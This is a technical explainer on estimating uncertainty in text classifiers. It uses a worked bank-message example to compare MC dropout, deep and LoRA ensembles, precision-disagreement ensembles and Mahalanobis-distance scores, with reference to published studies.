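| Q (ambiguous) | always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| U (unfamiliar) | 0.982 or 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.26 bits |

The recipe gets the same scores as the ordinary complaint. U is unusual only in z₂, and dropping z₂ doesn't change the output because the head gives it no weight. Dropout on the embedding can change the output only through directions that the head uses.

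Mutual information also predicts wrong labels poorly here. It is lowest at Q, where half the answers are wrong, and grows with the distance of z₁ from zero, because dropout removes more when the signal is strong. On the bank's ordinary messages, softmax response has an AUROC of about 0.80 for wrong labels. Sampled maximum probability ranks the messages in the same order, so its AUROC is the same. Mutual information and probability variance rank them in exactly the reverse order and get about 0.20, far worse than chance.

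This reversal is partly due to putting the whole signal into one coordinate. If 768 coordinates carried equal shares of the signal and the dropout rate were 0.1, the log-odds at P would vary with a standard deviation of only 0.024. All three messages would then have almost no mutual information, and the recipe would still look like the complaint.

More passes make the scores less noisy. The average probability at P has a standard error of 0.076 with 10 passes and 0.034 with 50. Using few passes also biases the estimate of mutual information downwards. With two passes, both draw the same value half the time, which makes the estimate 0, so it averages 0.13 bits instead of 0.26.

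Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, used 1,000 passes for most of their regression plots but found 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, got an F1 score (a measure of classification quality) on a set of newsgroup posts of 0.821 with one random pass, 0.862 with 10 and 0.859 with 50, and they settled on 50. These figures show how many passes it takes for the averaged answer to stop improving, but a stable ranking by mutual information may take more.

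### The Bayesian argument

Gal and Ghahramani gave MC dropout its theoretical basis. In Bayesian inference, one keeps every possible setting ω of the network's weights and gives each a probability based on how well it fits the data D. This distribution, p(ω | D), is the posterior. A prediction averages over all settings:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω), chosen to be as close to it as possible. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are the same. Making q close to the posterior amounts to minimizing

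−Σ_n ∫ q(ω) log p(y_n | x_n, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

where p(ω) is the prior, the distribution over weights before any data.

Gal and Ghahramani take q to be the distribution over weights that dropout produces. Each layer has a fixed weight matrix M, with randomly chosen columns set to zero. They estimate the integral for each training example with a single random mask, which turns the first term into the ordinary loss of dropout training. The KL term is approximately a penalty on large weights, which many developers already use as weight decay. Ordinary dropout training with this penalty therefore fits q, and each random pass uses weights sampled from an approximate posterior. The derivation covers networks of any depth but assumes dropout before every weight layer. Formally, such a network approximates a deep Gaussian process, which is a stack of Gaussian processes. Gaussian processes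 are distributions over functions, and the common ones become more uncertain away from the data.

Their experiments supported this reading. On ten regression datasets, MC dropout had a higher average log-likelihood than two other approximate Bayesian methods. They also trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements and tested them well past the last training point. All the predictions were poor. Their spread widened with distance from the training data in networks with ReLU units, whose output can grow without limit, but stayed bounded in networks with tanh units, whose output levels off.

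### Does the spread measure missing data?

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that the spread from dropout does not necessarily shrink. Copying every training example a hundred times leaves the average loss unchanged for every setting of the weights, so the best weights stay the same. The dropout rate also stays the same, and so does the spread. A Bayesian model that treated the copies as independent observations would become much more certain. For example, when estimating an average with a very weak prior, its standard deviation would fall by a factor of ten.

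Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", and copies are not really new evidence. The proof also holds weight decay fixed, while Gal and Ghahramani's formula divides it by the number of examples. But the bank's head has the same problem without any copying. If it is trained with dropout on unlimited data, the best log-odds are 2z₁ when the mask keeps z₁ and 0 when the mask drops it. P still has a mutual information of 0.13 bits, although there is nothing left to learn about the weights.

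One remedy is to learn the dropout rate from the data. In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), Gal, Hron and Kendall replace the all-or-nothing masks with a smooth approximation, so that training can adjust the rate along with the weights. They developed this method because getting well-calibrated uncertainty otherwise required searching over many rates, which is impractical for large models. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate brings dropout closer to exact Bayesian inference, but note that there is no guarantee of how quickly it converges.

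Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the form of q. In their regression example, each of ten weights could be on or off, so dropout gave probability to only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models. The true model was not among them and so had probability zero. The KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for approximations based on bell curves. Dropout also produces many separate peaks even when the true posterior has one, and their positions come from switching weights off rather than from uncertainty left by the data.

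They suggest instead that dropout changes the model by adding a prior belief that many weights are zero. The user sets the strength of this belief through the dropout rate, typically choosing the rate that gives the best accuracy. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the rate then controls both how strongly training is regularized and how large the reported uncertainty is.

The objection that dropout gives the true model zero probability matters less for a gate, because any finite set of trained models does the same and a gate needs only a useful ranking. The objection that the user's choice of dropout rate and the structure of the network largely determine the spread is more serious. If so, there is no general reason for the spread to be larger where data are missing.

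Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether MC dropout gives higher uncertainty where there is no training data. They sampled a wavy curve at 15, 50 or 150 points and left a gap in the middle. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network increased inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread from MC dropout stayed roughly constant everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, MC dropout also had large errors in the empty region with no increase in variance. Averaging over several training runs with different random starts, which is a form of ensemble, did produce more uncertainty in the gap.

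These networks were small, with two hidden layers, and Djupskås and colleagues say further experiments are needed before anyone can reject the method completely. Their result also seems to conflict with the carbon dioxide experiment, where the spread grew outside the data. Both results could be right, judging by the arithmetic of dropout.

### Dropout inside the encoder

Suppose an encoder computes z₁ as a sum of contributions c_j from hidden units. With dropout on those units, the variance of z₁ is

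Var(z₁) = [p / (1 − p)] · Σ_j c_j²

The variance depends on the size of the contributions, and the amount of training data does not appear in the formula. Far from the training data, ReLU units can produce very large values, so the variance grows. In a gap between two regions of data, the values may be ordinary, and so may the variance.

This also shows how dropout inside the encoder could detect the soup recipe. Suppose four units contribute 0.25 each to z₁ for the complaint P, while for the recipe U one unit contributes 3 and another −2, so that z₁ is 1 for both. At a dropout rate of 0.1, z₁ has a standard deviation of 0.17 for P and 1.2 for U. The head therefore receives unstable values for the recipe, and mutual information rises. Dropout on the final embedding alone doesn't produce this instability, because it is applied after the two large contributions have cancelled.

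Unfamiliar texts won't necessarily have such unstable embeddings. If the recipe reached z₁ = 1 through the same four units as the complaint, dropout in the encoder would give both the same score again. A familiar text with several strong but conflicting phrases could also get a high score. We would need experiments to find out how often each of these happens.

### What text experiments have found

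Most of the evidence favours keeping dropout active throughout the model. In *How Certain Is Your Transformer?* (2021), Shelmanov and colleagues found that MC dropout detected a transformer's errors better than softmax when all dropout layers were active, but that dropout in the last layer alone brought little benefit. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, a 2020 study by Brosse and colleagues found that last-layer dropout clearly improved on plain softmax but gave only part of the benefit of sampling the full network.

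Freezing the encoder may also make it harder for sampling methods to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Toure and Stephens replaced some training labels with random ones, which should raise only aleatoric uncertainty. When they had trained the whole image classifier with a sampling method, mutual information, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, hardly changed. With a frozen, pretrained encoder and a sampled head, its percentage increase was 0.7 to 1.8 times that of the aleatoric part. None of the sampling methods they tried, including MC dropout, made up for the frozen encoder. The experiment used images, but many text classifiers are built the same way.

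Holm and colleagues tested the low-compute version on text, running each encoder once and then making 50 random passes through the final dropout layer. They used five datasets of news, reviews and Wikipedia sentences and two classifiers, one using BERT embeddings. They compared calibration and measured how much the remaining predictions improved when the least certain 10 to 40 percent were removed. MC dropout gave the best uncertainty estimates overall, but softmax was competitive, sometimes better, and about ten times faster.

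Holm and colleagues did not test dropout in all layers, so their result provides little evidence about it. The result suggests that an owner who can repeat only the head may gain little from doing so. The comparison also put softmax at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they left out temperature scaling. Averaging over masks tends to lower confidence, as it does for P in the bank example, and temperature scaling can also lower an overconfident model's confidence, without repeated passes.

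Texts from classes absent from training are a harder test, because the right label is not among the model's options. In 2022, Van Landeghem and colleagues reported in *Benchmarking Scalable Predictive Uncertainty in Text Classification* that MC dropout underestimates uncertainty on such texts. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey still lists this as a general weakness of the method, especially far from the training data. They attribute it to the dropout masks, which produce only models close to a single trained solution and so miss quite different solutions that also fit the data.

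Another approach measures how much the embedding moves, rather than using the head's output. Nguyen, Lu and colleagues, in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), run an input several times with dropout on and record its vector at every layer. For each layer, they take the largest distance between any two of these vectors. This can detect movement in directions that the head does not use.

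Nguyen and colleagues found that the choice of distance was crucial when they trained a network on handwritten digits and showed it letters. With Euclidean distance, the vectors for the letters were less spread out than those for the digits, when they should have been more spread out. Unfamiliar inputs tended to have shorter vectors, and short vectors lie close together even when they point in different directions. For example, two vectors of length 10 at 30 degrees to each other are a distance of 5.2 apart, while two of length 4 at 60 degrees are only 4 apart. Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle, gives 0.13 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. With cosine distance, the vectors for the letters were more spread out than those for the digits.

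Adding these cosine distances to entropy, mutual information and the highest probability improved detection of unfamiliar inputs in images, text and malware. Computing the distances takes little extra computation if a system already runs MC dropout.

### Models trained without dropout

Dropout sampling assumes that the model was trained with dropout. BERT was, but many larger language models were not. For example, Google pretrained its 2022 model PaLM without dropout and used it only for fine-tuning, usually at a rate of 0.1. Companies rarely publish these settings for their newest commercial models.

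One can insert random masks into a model trained without them, but Gal and Ghahramani's argument does not apply to it. Training never minimized the loss under random masks, so the masks do not sample from a fitted approximation to the posterior. The spread then measures how sensitive the output is to masking. It might still correlate with errors, but a user would have to show this for each model and choose the dropout rate by experiment. In the bank example, the mutual information at P is 0.26 bits for the head trained without dropout and 0.13 bits for the head trained with it, and neither figure reflects a lack of data.

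Fine-tuning often brings dropout back in a small part of the model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original weights stay frozen. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind, a layer with frozen weights W computes

h = Wx + BA(m ⊙ x)

where A and B are small trained matrices, m is the dropout mask with its rescaling, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mask affects only the adapter's contribution. At the start of training, B is normally zero, so masks would produce no spread at all.

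Suppose the bank's frozen model supplies log-odds of 1.6z₁ and the adapter adds 0.4z₁. With dropout at a rate of 0.5 on the adapter alone, P gets log-odds of 2.4 or 1.6, and its mutual information is 0.012 bits, the same as the recipe's. This sampling measures uncertainty only about what fine-tuning added and treats everything the model learned in pretraining as certain. A low score could mean that the adapter has learned its task well, or that it contributes almost nothing for that text.

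## Ensembles of fine-tuned models

Unlike dropout sampling, which varies a single trained model, a deep ensemble compares several separately trained ones. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Each of the M networks starts from different random weights and trains on all the data in its own random order. The ensemble then averages their class probabilities.

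The training loss must be lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The usual log loss and the Brier score both qualify. The recommended ensemble size is five networks. An optional step, training on inputs with small changes designed to raise the loss, helped only on some datasets.

Older ensemble methods often train each member on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, so each member sees only about 63 percent of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse, and that random starting weights and a random order of examples made the members different enough. They measure disagreement by summing the KL divergence of each member's prediction from the average prediction. This sum equals the number of members times the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member.

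On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, a single network misclassified 22.2 percent of the images, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1 percent, and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7 percent. Another experiment trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. As the ensemble grew, the entropy of its predictions for letters rose much faster than that of MC dropout with the same number of passes, and MC dropout remained very confident about some letters. An ensemble requires a full training run for each member and a full pass through each member for every input.

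### Why separately trained networks disagree

Training determines a network's output only where there are data. Suppose the bank's head computes log-odds of 2z₁ + bz₂. A training message with predicted probability p and label y (1 for a complaint, 0 otherwise) changes b in proportion to (p − y)z₂. If every training message had z₂ = 0, b would keep its random starting value. Several heads with different starting values of b would then give the same predictions on all the training data but different predictions for the soup recipe, for which z₂ is 3.

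In a deep network, different starting weights can also lead training to quite different solutions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained image classifiers from several random starts. The trained networks had similar accuracy, but their weight vectors were almost at right angles and the networks labeled many images differently. Networks saved at different points in a single run were much more alike, as were networks sampled around one trained network by using dropout or adding random noise to its weights.

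Fort and colleagues plotted disagreement between networks against accuracy, because an inaccurate network also disagrees with a good one. Networks trained from different starting points combined the two better than any of the sampling methods, and the difference grew with harder tasks and more powerful networks. This supports the criticism, at least for images, that dropout masks produce only models close to a single solution.

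An early test on text also favoured ensembles. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained a small LSTM on ten of the twenty topics in a newsgroup collection, and it reached 95.5 percent accuracy on them. They mixed in posts from the other ten topics, or sentences from an unrelated corpus. An ensemble of ten LSTMs was clearly the most accurate method on answers above a given confidence. It was also the only method with consistently higher entropy on the unseen topics. Temperature scaling hardly raised uncertainty on those topics, and dropout in only the last layer did worse than the plain network.

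The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the ensemble used ten trained networks and dropout used only five random passes. A more important limitation today is that each LSTM started from its own random weights, whereas developers now normally build text classifiers by fine-tuning a pretrained model.

### Members that share a checkpoint

*Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) points out that pretraining costs so much that providers usually release only one checkpoint, or saved set of trained weights. The members of a fine-tuned ensemble therefore typically all start from the same checkpoint. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fine-tuned models, as a result, end up in the same low-loss region of weight space, called the pre-train basin, and so have limited diversity.

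For example, suppose the bank has two ensembles of five heads, and each head has weights (2, b). In the first ensemble, b is −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which could happen if the heads had separate random starts and little data to correct them along z₂. In the second, b is −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which could happen if all five heads started from a checkpoint with b = 0 and fine-tuning barely changed it.

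| Input | Average probability, b from −2 to 2 | Mutual information | Average probability, b from −0.2 to 0.2 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (familiar) | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 | 0 |
| Q (ambiguous) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| U (unfamiliar) | 0.632 | 0.64 bits | 0.874 | 0.014 bits |

The probability of the recipe ranges from 0.02 to almost 1 across the heads of the first ensemble, and from 0.80 to 0.93 across those of the second. The mutual information is 0.44 nats for the first ensemble and 0.01 nats for the second. Averaging also lowers the first ensemble's confidence enough that a gate on softmax response, with the earlier threshold of 0.2, withholds the recipe, whereas the same gate releases it with the second ensemble.

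A gate on mutual information needs only a good ranking, so a small score isn't necessarily a problem. If the heads differed only in b, the recipe would rank above almost every ordinary message, even in the second ensemble. But real models differ in other ways too. If each head also adds its own constant to the log-odds, between −0.6 and 0.6 and unrelated to its b, then in the second ensemble P gets 0.014 bits, the recipe 0.028 and Q 0.031. The gate can no longer withhold the recipe without also withholding ambiguous messages like Q. In the first ensemble, the recipe would still score about 0.7 bits, far above P and Q.

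Errors that all the members share are worse, because they cause no disagreement at all. If the checkpoint had b = 2 and fine-tuning left it there, every head would call the recipe a complaint with a probability of 0.9997. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, separate the two kinds of error. Let L̄ be the members' average log loss, L_ens the loss of their pooled prediction, and E the lowest loss that any model could reach. Then

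L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_ens) + (L_ens − E)

The first bracket is the reduction in error from pooling the members' predictions, which an ensemble can detect as disagreement among them. The second is the error that remains after pooling, including any error the members share. Mutual information leaves out uncertainty that the members share. That uncertainty appears instead in the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is usually interpreted as aleatoric.

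They estimated both parts for public language models of many sizes. In one family whose members differ only in their random seed, ten times as many parameters reduce the disagreement by about 31 percent and the remaining error by about 42 percent, according to the fitted curves. Disagreement would therefore make up more of the total error in larger models. These figures depend on an estimate of E, which nobody can observe for real text.

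Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small character-level models that shared the first part of their training and then branched. The later the models branched, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a regular curve. They infer that ensemble members fine-tuned from one checkpoint lose diversity for the same reason. This is plausible but an extrapolation, because fine-tuning on a new task differs from continuing the same training with the data in another order. Direct measurements, such as those by Xiao and colleagues, are needed to establish how much disagreement remains in text classifiers.

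Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that ensembles improved as their members moved further from the checkpoint within the basin, but got worse when the members left the basin, because they lost the benefits of pretraining. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) starts from differently pretrained models instead. When there was little data for the task, this produced better ensembles than varying the fine-tuning. The method usually fine-tuned 15 pretrained models with four learning-rate schedules each, which gave 60 candidates for the ensemble. A bank could do something similar with encoders from several developers, although it would have to run several full models for every message.

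### Cheaper versions and what they leave shared

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, note that even five large language models often don't fit in memory together. Ensembles can save memory by sharing weights between members, but each way of sharing limits what the members can disagree about. The table shows how many weights each additional member would add to one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

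| Ensemble | What differs between members | New weights per member in this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | everything | 16.8 million |
| LoRA, rank 8 | a low-rank addition to the layer | 65,536 |
| BatchEnsemble | one factor per input and per output | 8,192 |
| Singular value ensemble | the strength of each direction in the layer | 4,096 |
| Several heads | only the head | 0 |

When the models in an ensemble share one encoder and differ only in their heads, each input needs only one pass through the encoder. But each head gives the same output for two texts with the same embedding, so the heads cannot detect a difference that the encoder has lost. Linear heads can also end up identical. If they all train on the same embeddings and the labels are noisy, the log loss normally has a single minimum, and training to convergence brings every head to it regardless of starting weights.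 *RewardUQ* (2026), which applies head ensembles to reward models, uses small networks as heads and adds a penalty that keeps each one near its own random starting weights.

In BatchEnsemble, all members share a weight matrix W, and each member multiplies the weight in row i and column j by its own factors s_i and r_j. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, split each matrix into directions that all members share, and give each member its own singular values, which set the strength of each direction. They report results comparable to those of an explicit ensemble while adding under 1 percent more parameters.

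Both designs fail on the recipe if the bank applies them only to its head. The shared weights are (2, 0), and multiplying the zero by any factor leaves it zero. The only direction with a nonzero weight is that of z₁, so the members would disagree about the recipe exactly as much as about P. The same changes within the encoder could alter the recipe's embedding, so a full model might do better.

LoRA ensembles are less restricted. Each member m has its own adapter, so a layer computes Wx + B_m A_m x. In the bank's adapter example, fine-tuning has to add 0.4z₁ to the frozen model's log-odds. With a rank of one, A_m is a pair of random numbers (a₁, a₂), and B_m is a single number that starts at zero. If the training messages don't vary along z₂, training never changes a₂. It adjusts the other two numbers until B_m a₁ = 0.4, and the adapter also adds 0.4(a₂/a₁)z₂. Because a₂/a₁ is random, the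 members disagree about the recipe.

The disagreement is proportional to the 0.4 that fine-tuning had to add. At rank 8, the random terms partly cancel and b is typically around 0.15, close to the second ensemble above. So a LoRA ensemble may disagree least on tasks the pretrained model could almost do already, no matter how unfamiliar the text is.

Wang and colleagues report that LoRA ensembles consistently improve accuracy and uncertainty estimates, including when combined with other regularization. Balabanov and Linander (2024) also use LoRA ensembles in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*. An improvement over one fine-tuned model doesn't show how close these ensembles come to ensembles of separately pretrained models. LoRA ensembles also save memory but not forward passes, since each adapter inside the encoder needs its own pass.

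Bayesian versions of LoRA train one adapter and put a distribution over its weights. A common choice is the Laplace approximation, which, as Gillis and Trappenberg explain, fits a bell curve around the trained weights based on the curvature of the loss. For b in the bank's head, and without a prior, the variance is

Var(b) = 1 / Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) z₂ᵢ²

where i runs over the training messages. An ordinary message adds about 0.028 to the sum, so after 1,800 messages the standard deviation of b is about 0.14, the same as in the second ensemble. Unlike the spread from dropout, this one does shrink as data accumulate. But all the samples still lie around a single solution, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expect such methods to lose diversity in the same way as late branching.

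### Disagreement between two precisions

*One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) tested an ensemble that needs no training. Its two members have the same weights and differ only in quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. The paper used two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and 8,398 multiple-choice questions. An 8-bit copy of the model answered each question, and a copy with 3 to 6 bits received the same prompt. Khan and T chose the best lower-precision copy and uncertainty score on half the questions and tested them on the other half. The best score was one minus the probability that the 6-bit copy gave to the 8-bit copy's answer.

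| Score for detecting wrong answers | AUROC, 0.6B model | AUROC, 1.7B model | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit answer | 0.682 | 0.767 | none |
| Disagreement with the 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 | 0.76 of an 8-bit pass |
| Disagreement after reordering the options | 0.732 | 0.809 | one 8-bit pass |

Using the second copy worked no better than using the first copy's entropy, which doesn't require a second copy. Rounding also had no advantage over random noise. For the smaller model, noise as large as the 4-bit rounding error gave an average AUROC of 0.597, against 0.550 for rounding, and different noise draws ranged from 0.531 to 0.649. Very coarse rounding was harmful. The 3-bit copy answered at close to chance level and disagreed most with confident answers, so one measure of its disagreement had an AUROC of 0.410.

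Changing the input was most effective. Khan and T moved each answer option by one position and ran the 8-bit copy again. At 50 percent coverage, the smaller model was then right on 66.2 percent of the questions it answered, compared with 62.3 percent using entropy and 63.0 percent using the 6-bit copy. They simulated the quantization, and both models are far smaller than current commercial ones. Every question had a correct option, so the results are weak evidence about texts like the recipe.

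### Would one larger model do as well?

An ensemble of five models uses five times the compute of one, and that compute could go to a single larger model instead. Abe and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* As Khan and T summarize it, the benefits of deep ensembles for uncertainty and robustness do not always exceed those of a single larger network.

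Ovadia and colleagues had already run a similar test on images, doubling the number of filters in their networks. This did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium to strong distortion, while ensembling did. But doubling the filters gives a network roughly four times as many weights, and their ensembles had ten members, so the larger networks still had fewer weights than the ensembles.

In a newer study of language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that ensembles became competitive with one larger model as scale grew, when both had the same total number of parameters and the same amount of data. They measured log loss, which does not show how well either option ranks answers for a gate. The result also does not carry over directly to ensembles whose members are fine-tuned from one checkpoint.

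The objection is strongest for familiar messages, where a more accurate model may be all the bank needs. It is weaker for unfamiliar messages such as the recipe, because a larger model that learned the same logit, 2z₁, would still give the recipe a probability of 0.881. A larger encoder might represent the recipe differently, but the classification task doesn't require it to.

### When both kinds of uncertainty give the same ranking

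In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often rank inputs in much the same order, according to a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues that Toure and Stephens cite. Mutual information, which is supposed to add something that entropy lacks, may therefore add little, and a gate that uses five models may produce nearly the same decisions as a gate that uses one.

For two classes and small disagreements, the arithmetic shows how this happens. In nats,

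I ≈ ½ · p̄(1 − p̄) · Var(log-odds)

where the variance is taken over the members. The factor p̄(1 − p̄) is largest at 0.5, just like entropy. If the variance is about the same for every input, mutual information therefore ranks inputs exactly as entropy does. This is the effect of the random constants in the bank example, which gave Q a higher score than P. Mutual information adds something new only if the variance rises where data are missing, as it does through b at the recipe. A shared checkpoint weakens that part of the variance, which may be why, as Toure and Stephens report, de Jong and colleagues found in 2026 that pretrained ensembles separate the two kinds of uncertainty less well than ensembles trained from scratch.

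De Jong and colleagues also defend the scores by proving that valid estimates of the two uncertainties must be correlated, so the correlation alone is not a defect. This makes sense for text, since unusual messages are often ambiguous too. They propose judging estimators by a different property, orthogonality, which Toure and Stephens say no current method fully achieves.

A disagreement score that overlaps with entropy can still help a gate if it separates right from wrong answers among inputs with similar entropy. Khan and T's disagreement score had a rank correlation of 0.832 with entropy. They divided the smaller model's questions into thirds by entropy and measured how well each score detected wrong answers within each third. In the most confident third, the AUROC was 0.673 for entropy and 0.658 for disagreement. It was 0.551 and 0.580 in the middle third, and 0.537 and 0.550 in the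 least confident third. Adding several disagreement measures to the confidence scores raised the overall AUROC by only 0.009.

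## Distance and density scores in embedding space

Dropout sampling and ensembles can detect an out-of-distribution text only if their predictions for it vary. Distance and density scores instead measure how far the text's embedding lies from the embeddings of the training texts, using the embedding before the output head discards some of its information. Most need one pass through the encoder and no retraining.

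### Mahalanobis distance

The recipe U lies 3 units from the centre of the complaints, and so does a message at (4, 0). Euclidean distance rates them alike. But 3 units are six standard deviations along z₂ and only three along z₁. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by dividing each direction by the spread of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, made it a standard score for neural networks:

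1. Compute the embedding z_i of every training text and average the embeddings of each class c to get its centre μ_c.
2. Subtract from each embedding the centre of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix S from all N remainders: S = (1/N) Σ_i (z_i − μ_c(i))(z_i − μ_c(i))ᵀ
3. For a new text with embedding z, take the smallest squared distance to any centre: MD(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

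The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that S is not the covariance of the whole dataset, which would also include the gaps between the class centres. Along z₁, for example, the variance is 1 in the bank's S and 2 in the whole dataset.

| Input | Squared distance to complaints | Squared distance to other messages | Mahalanobis score | Log-odds from the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
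| P (familiar) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Q (ambiguous) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| U (unfamiliar) | 36 | 40 | 36 | 2 |

In a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), 99 percent of points have a squared distance from the centre below 9.21. With that cutoff, the score flags U but not Q. It also withholds about 0.65 percent of the bank's ordinary messages.

The 36 that U adds to both squared distances is the part that cancels in the head's log-odds.

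If the embeddings of each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance, Bayes' rule gives exactly a softmax layer. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest that the embeddings of a trained softmax classifier might be roughly Gaussian within each class. This does not strictly follow, because other distributions lead to the same softmax layer, but they found that assigning each image to the nearest class centre was as accurate as using the softmax.

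Mahalanobis distance alone accounts for only part of the reported improvement over softmax. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers. With thresholds set to accept 95 percent of the familiar images, softmax detected 32 percent of the house numbers and plain Mahalanobis distance detected 55 percent. Reaching 96 percent required two additions, a weighted sum of distances from many layers and a small change to each image that reduced its distance. The second has no direct equivalent for text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount.

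Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied the plain Mahalanobis score to fine-tuned transformers. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, it had an AUROC of 0.984 for detecting requests outside the 150 known intents, against 0.971 for softmax. Wrong labels in the dataset were a leading cause of the remaining errors, but the detector also accepted some unsupported requests that were similar to known intents. For example, it accepted "read my friend's text message", although the assistant could send text messages but not read them aloud.

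### Too many dimensions, too few examples

A BERT embedding has 768 dimensions, so S has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that the estimate has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The examples then have no spread in some directions, and the formula would divide by zero there. CLINC150 has 100 training requests per intent, too few to estimate a covariance matrix for each intent, but pooling the intents gives 15,000 requests for a single matrix. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives the same reason for sharing the covariance.

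A matrix that has an inverse may still be a poor estimate. With Gaussian embeddings in D dimensions, N training texts and K classes, a new familiar text has an expected squared distance from its own centre of roughly

D · N / (N − K − D − 1)

This average is about 820 for CLINC150 and about 3,400 for a bank with two classes and 1,000 training messages. The average over the training texts themselves is exactly D, or 768, whatever the sample size. The textbook cutoff for 99 percent of texts is about 862, so this bank would withhold practically every new message. Choosing the cutoff on messages kept out of the estimate solves that problem, but the ranking still depends too much on directions where the sample happened to vary little.

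Shrinkage, a standard remedy, moves the estimate towards a simpler matrix, for instance by adding a constant to every variance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the matrix in a more elaborate way, which raised the average AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.69 to 0.80 on unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones. Podolskiy and colleagues found that replacing the class centres with one overall centre, which needs no labels, made the score less sensitive to a small training set.

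### Which directions count

Mahalanobis distance is a sum over directions. If λ_d is the variance of the training data in direction d and l_d is how far the new embedding deviates from the centre in that direction, then

MD = Σ_d l_d² / λ_d

For a familiar text, each direction adds about 1 to the score, whether or not that direction is relevant to what is unusual. In 768 dimensions, the sum averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. A recipe that deviated by six standard deviations in a single direction would add 36, which is less than one standard deviation of the sum, and would usually pass a cutoff of 862. The score works better when a text deviates in many directions at once.

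Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, observed this dilution in an image classifier. The unfamiliar images differed from the familiar ones in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The other directions added about the same amount for both and drowned out the difference. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, with centre μ₀ and covariance S₀:

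RMD(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ S₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

Directions in which the classes don't differ contribute nearly the same amount to both terms and cancel. Apart from constants, RMD is a likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and the data as a whole. RMD raised the AUROC in that experiment from 0.75 to 0.81. On CLINC150, it raised the AUROC of a BERT model without fine-tuning from 0.755 to 0.920, but with fine-tuning both scores had an AUROC of about 0.98.

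Relative distance also cancels the contribution of z₂, the only direction that shows the recipe is unfamiliar. The bank's overall distribution has its centre at (0, 0), with variances of 2 and 0.25. P gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, Q gets 1 − 0 = 1, and U gets 36 − 36.5 = −0.5. The recipe again gets the same score as the complaint, because the classes don't differ along z₂. The correction therefore depends on unfamiliar texts differing from familiar ones in the same directions in which the classes differ from each other.

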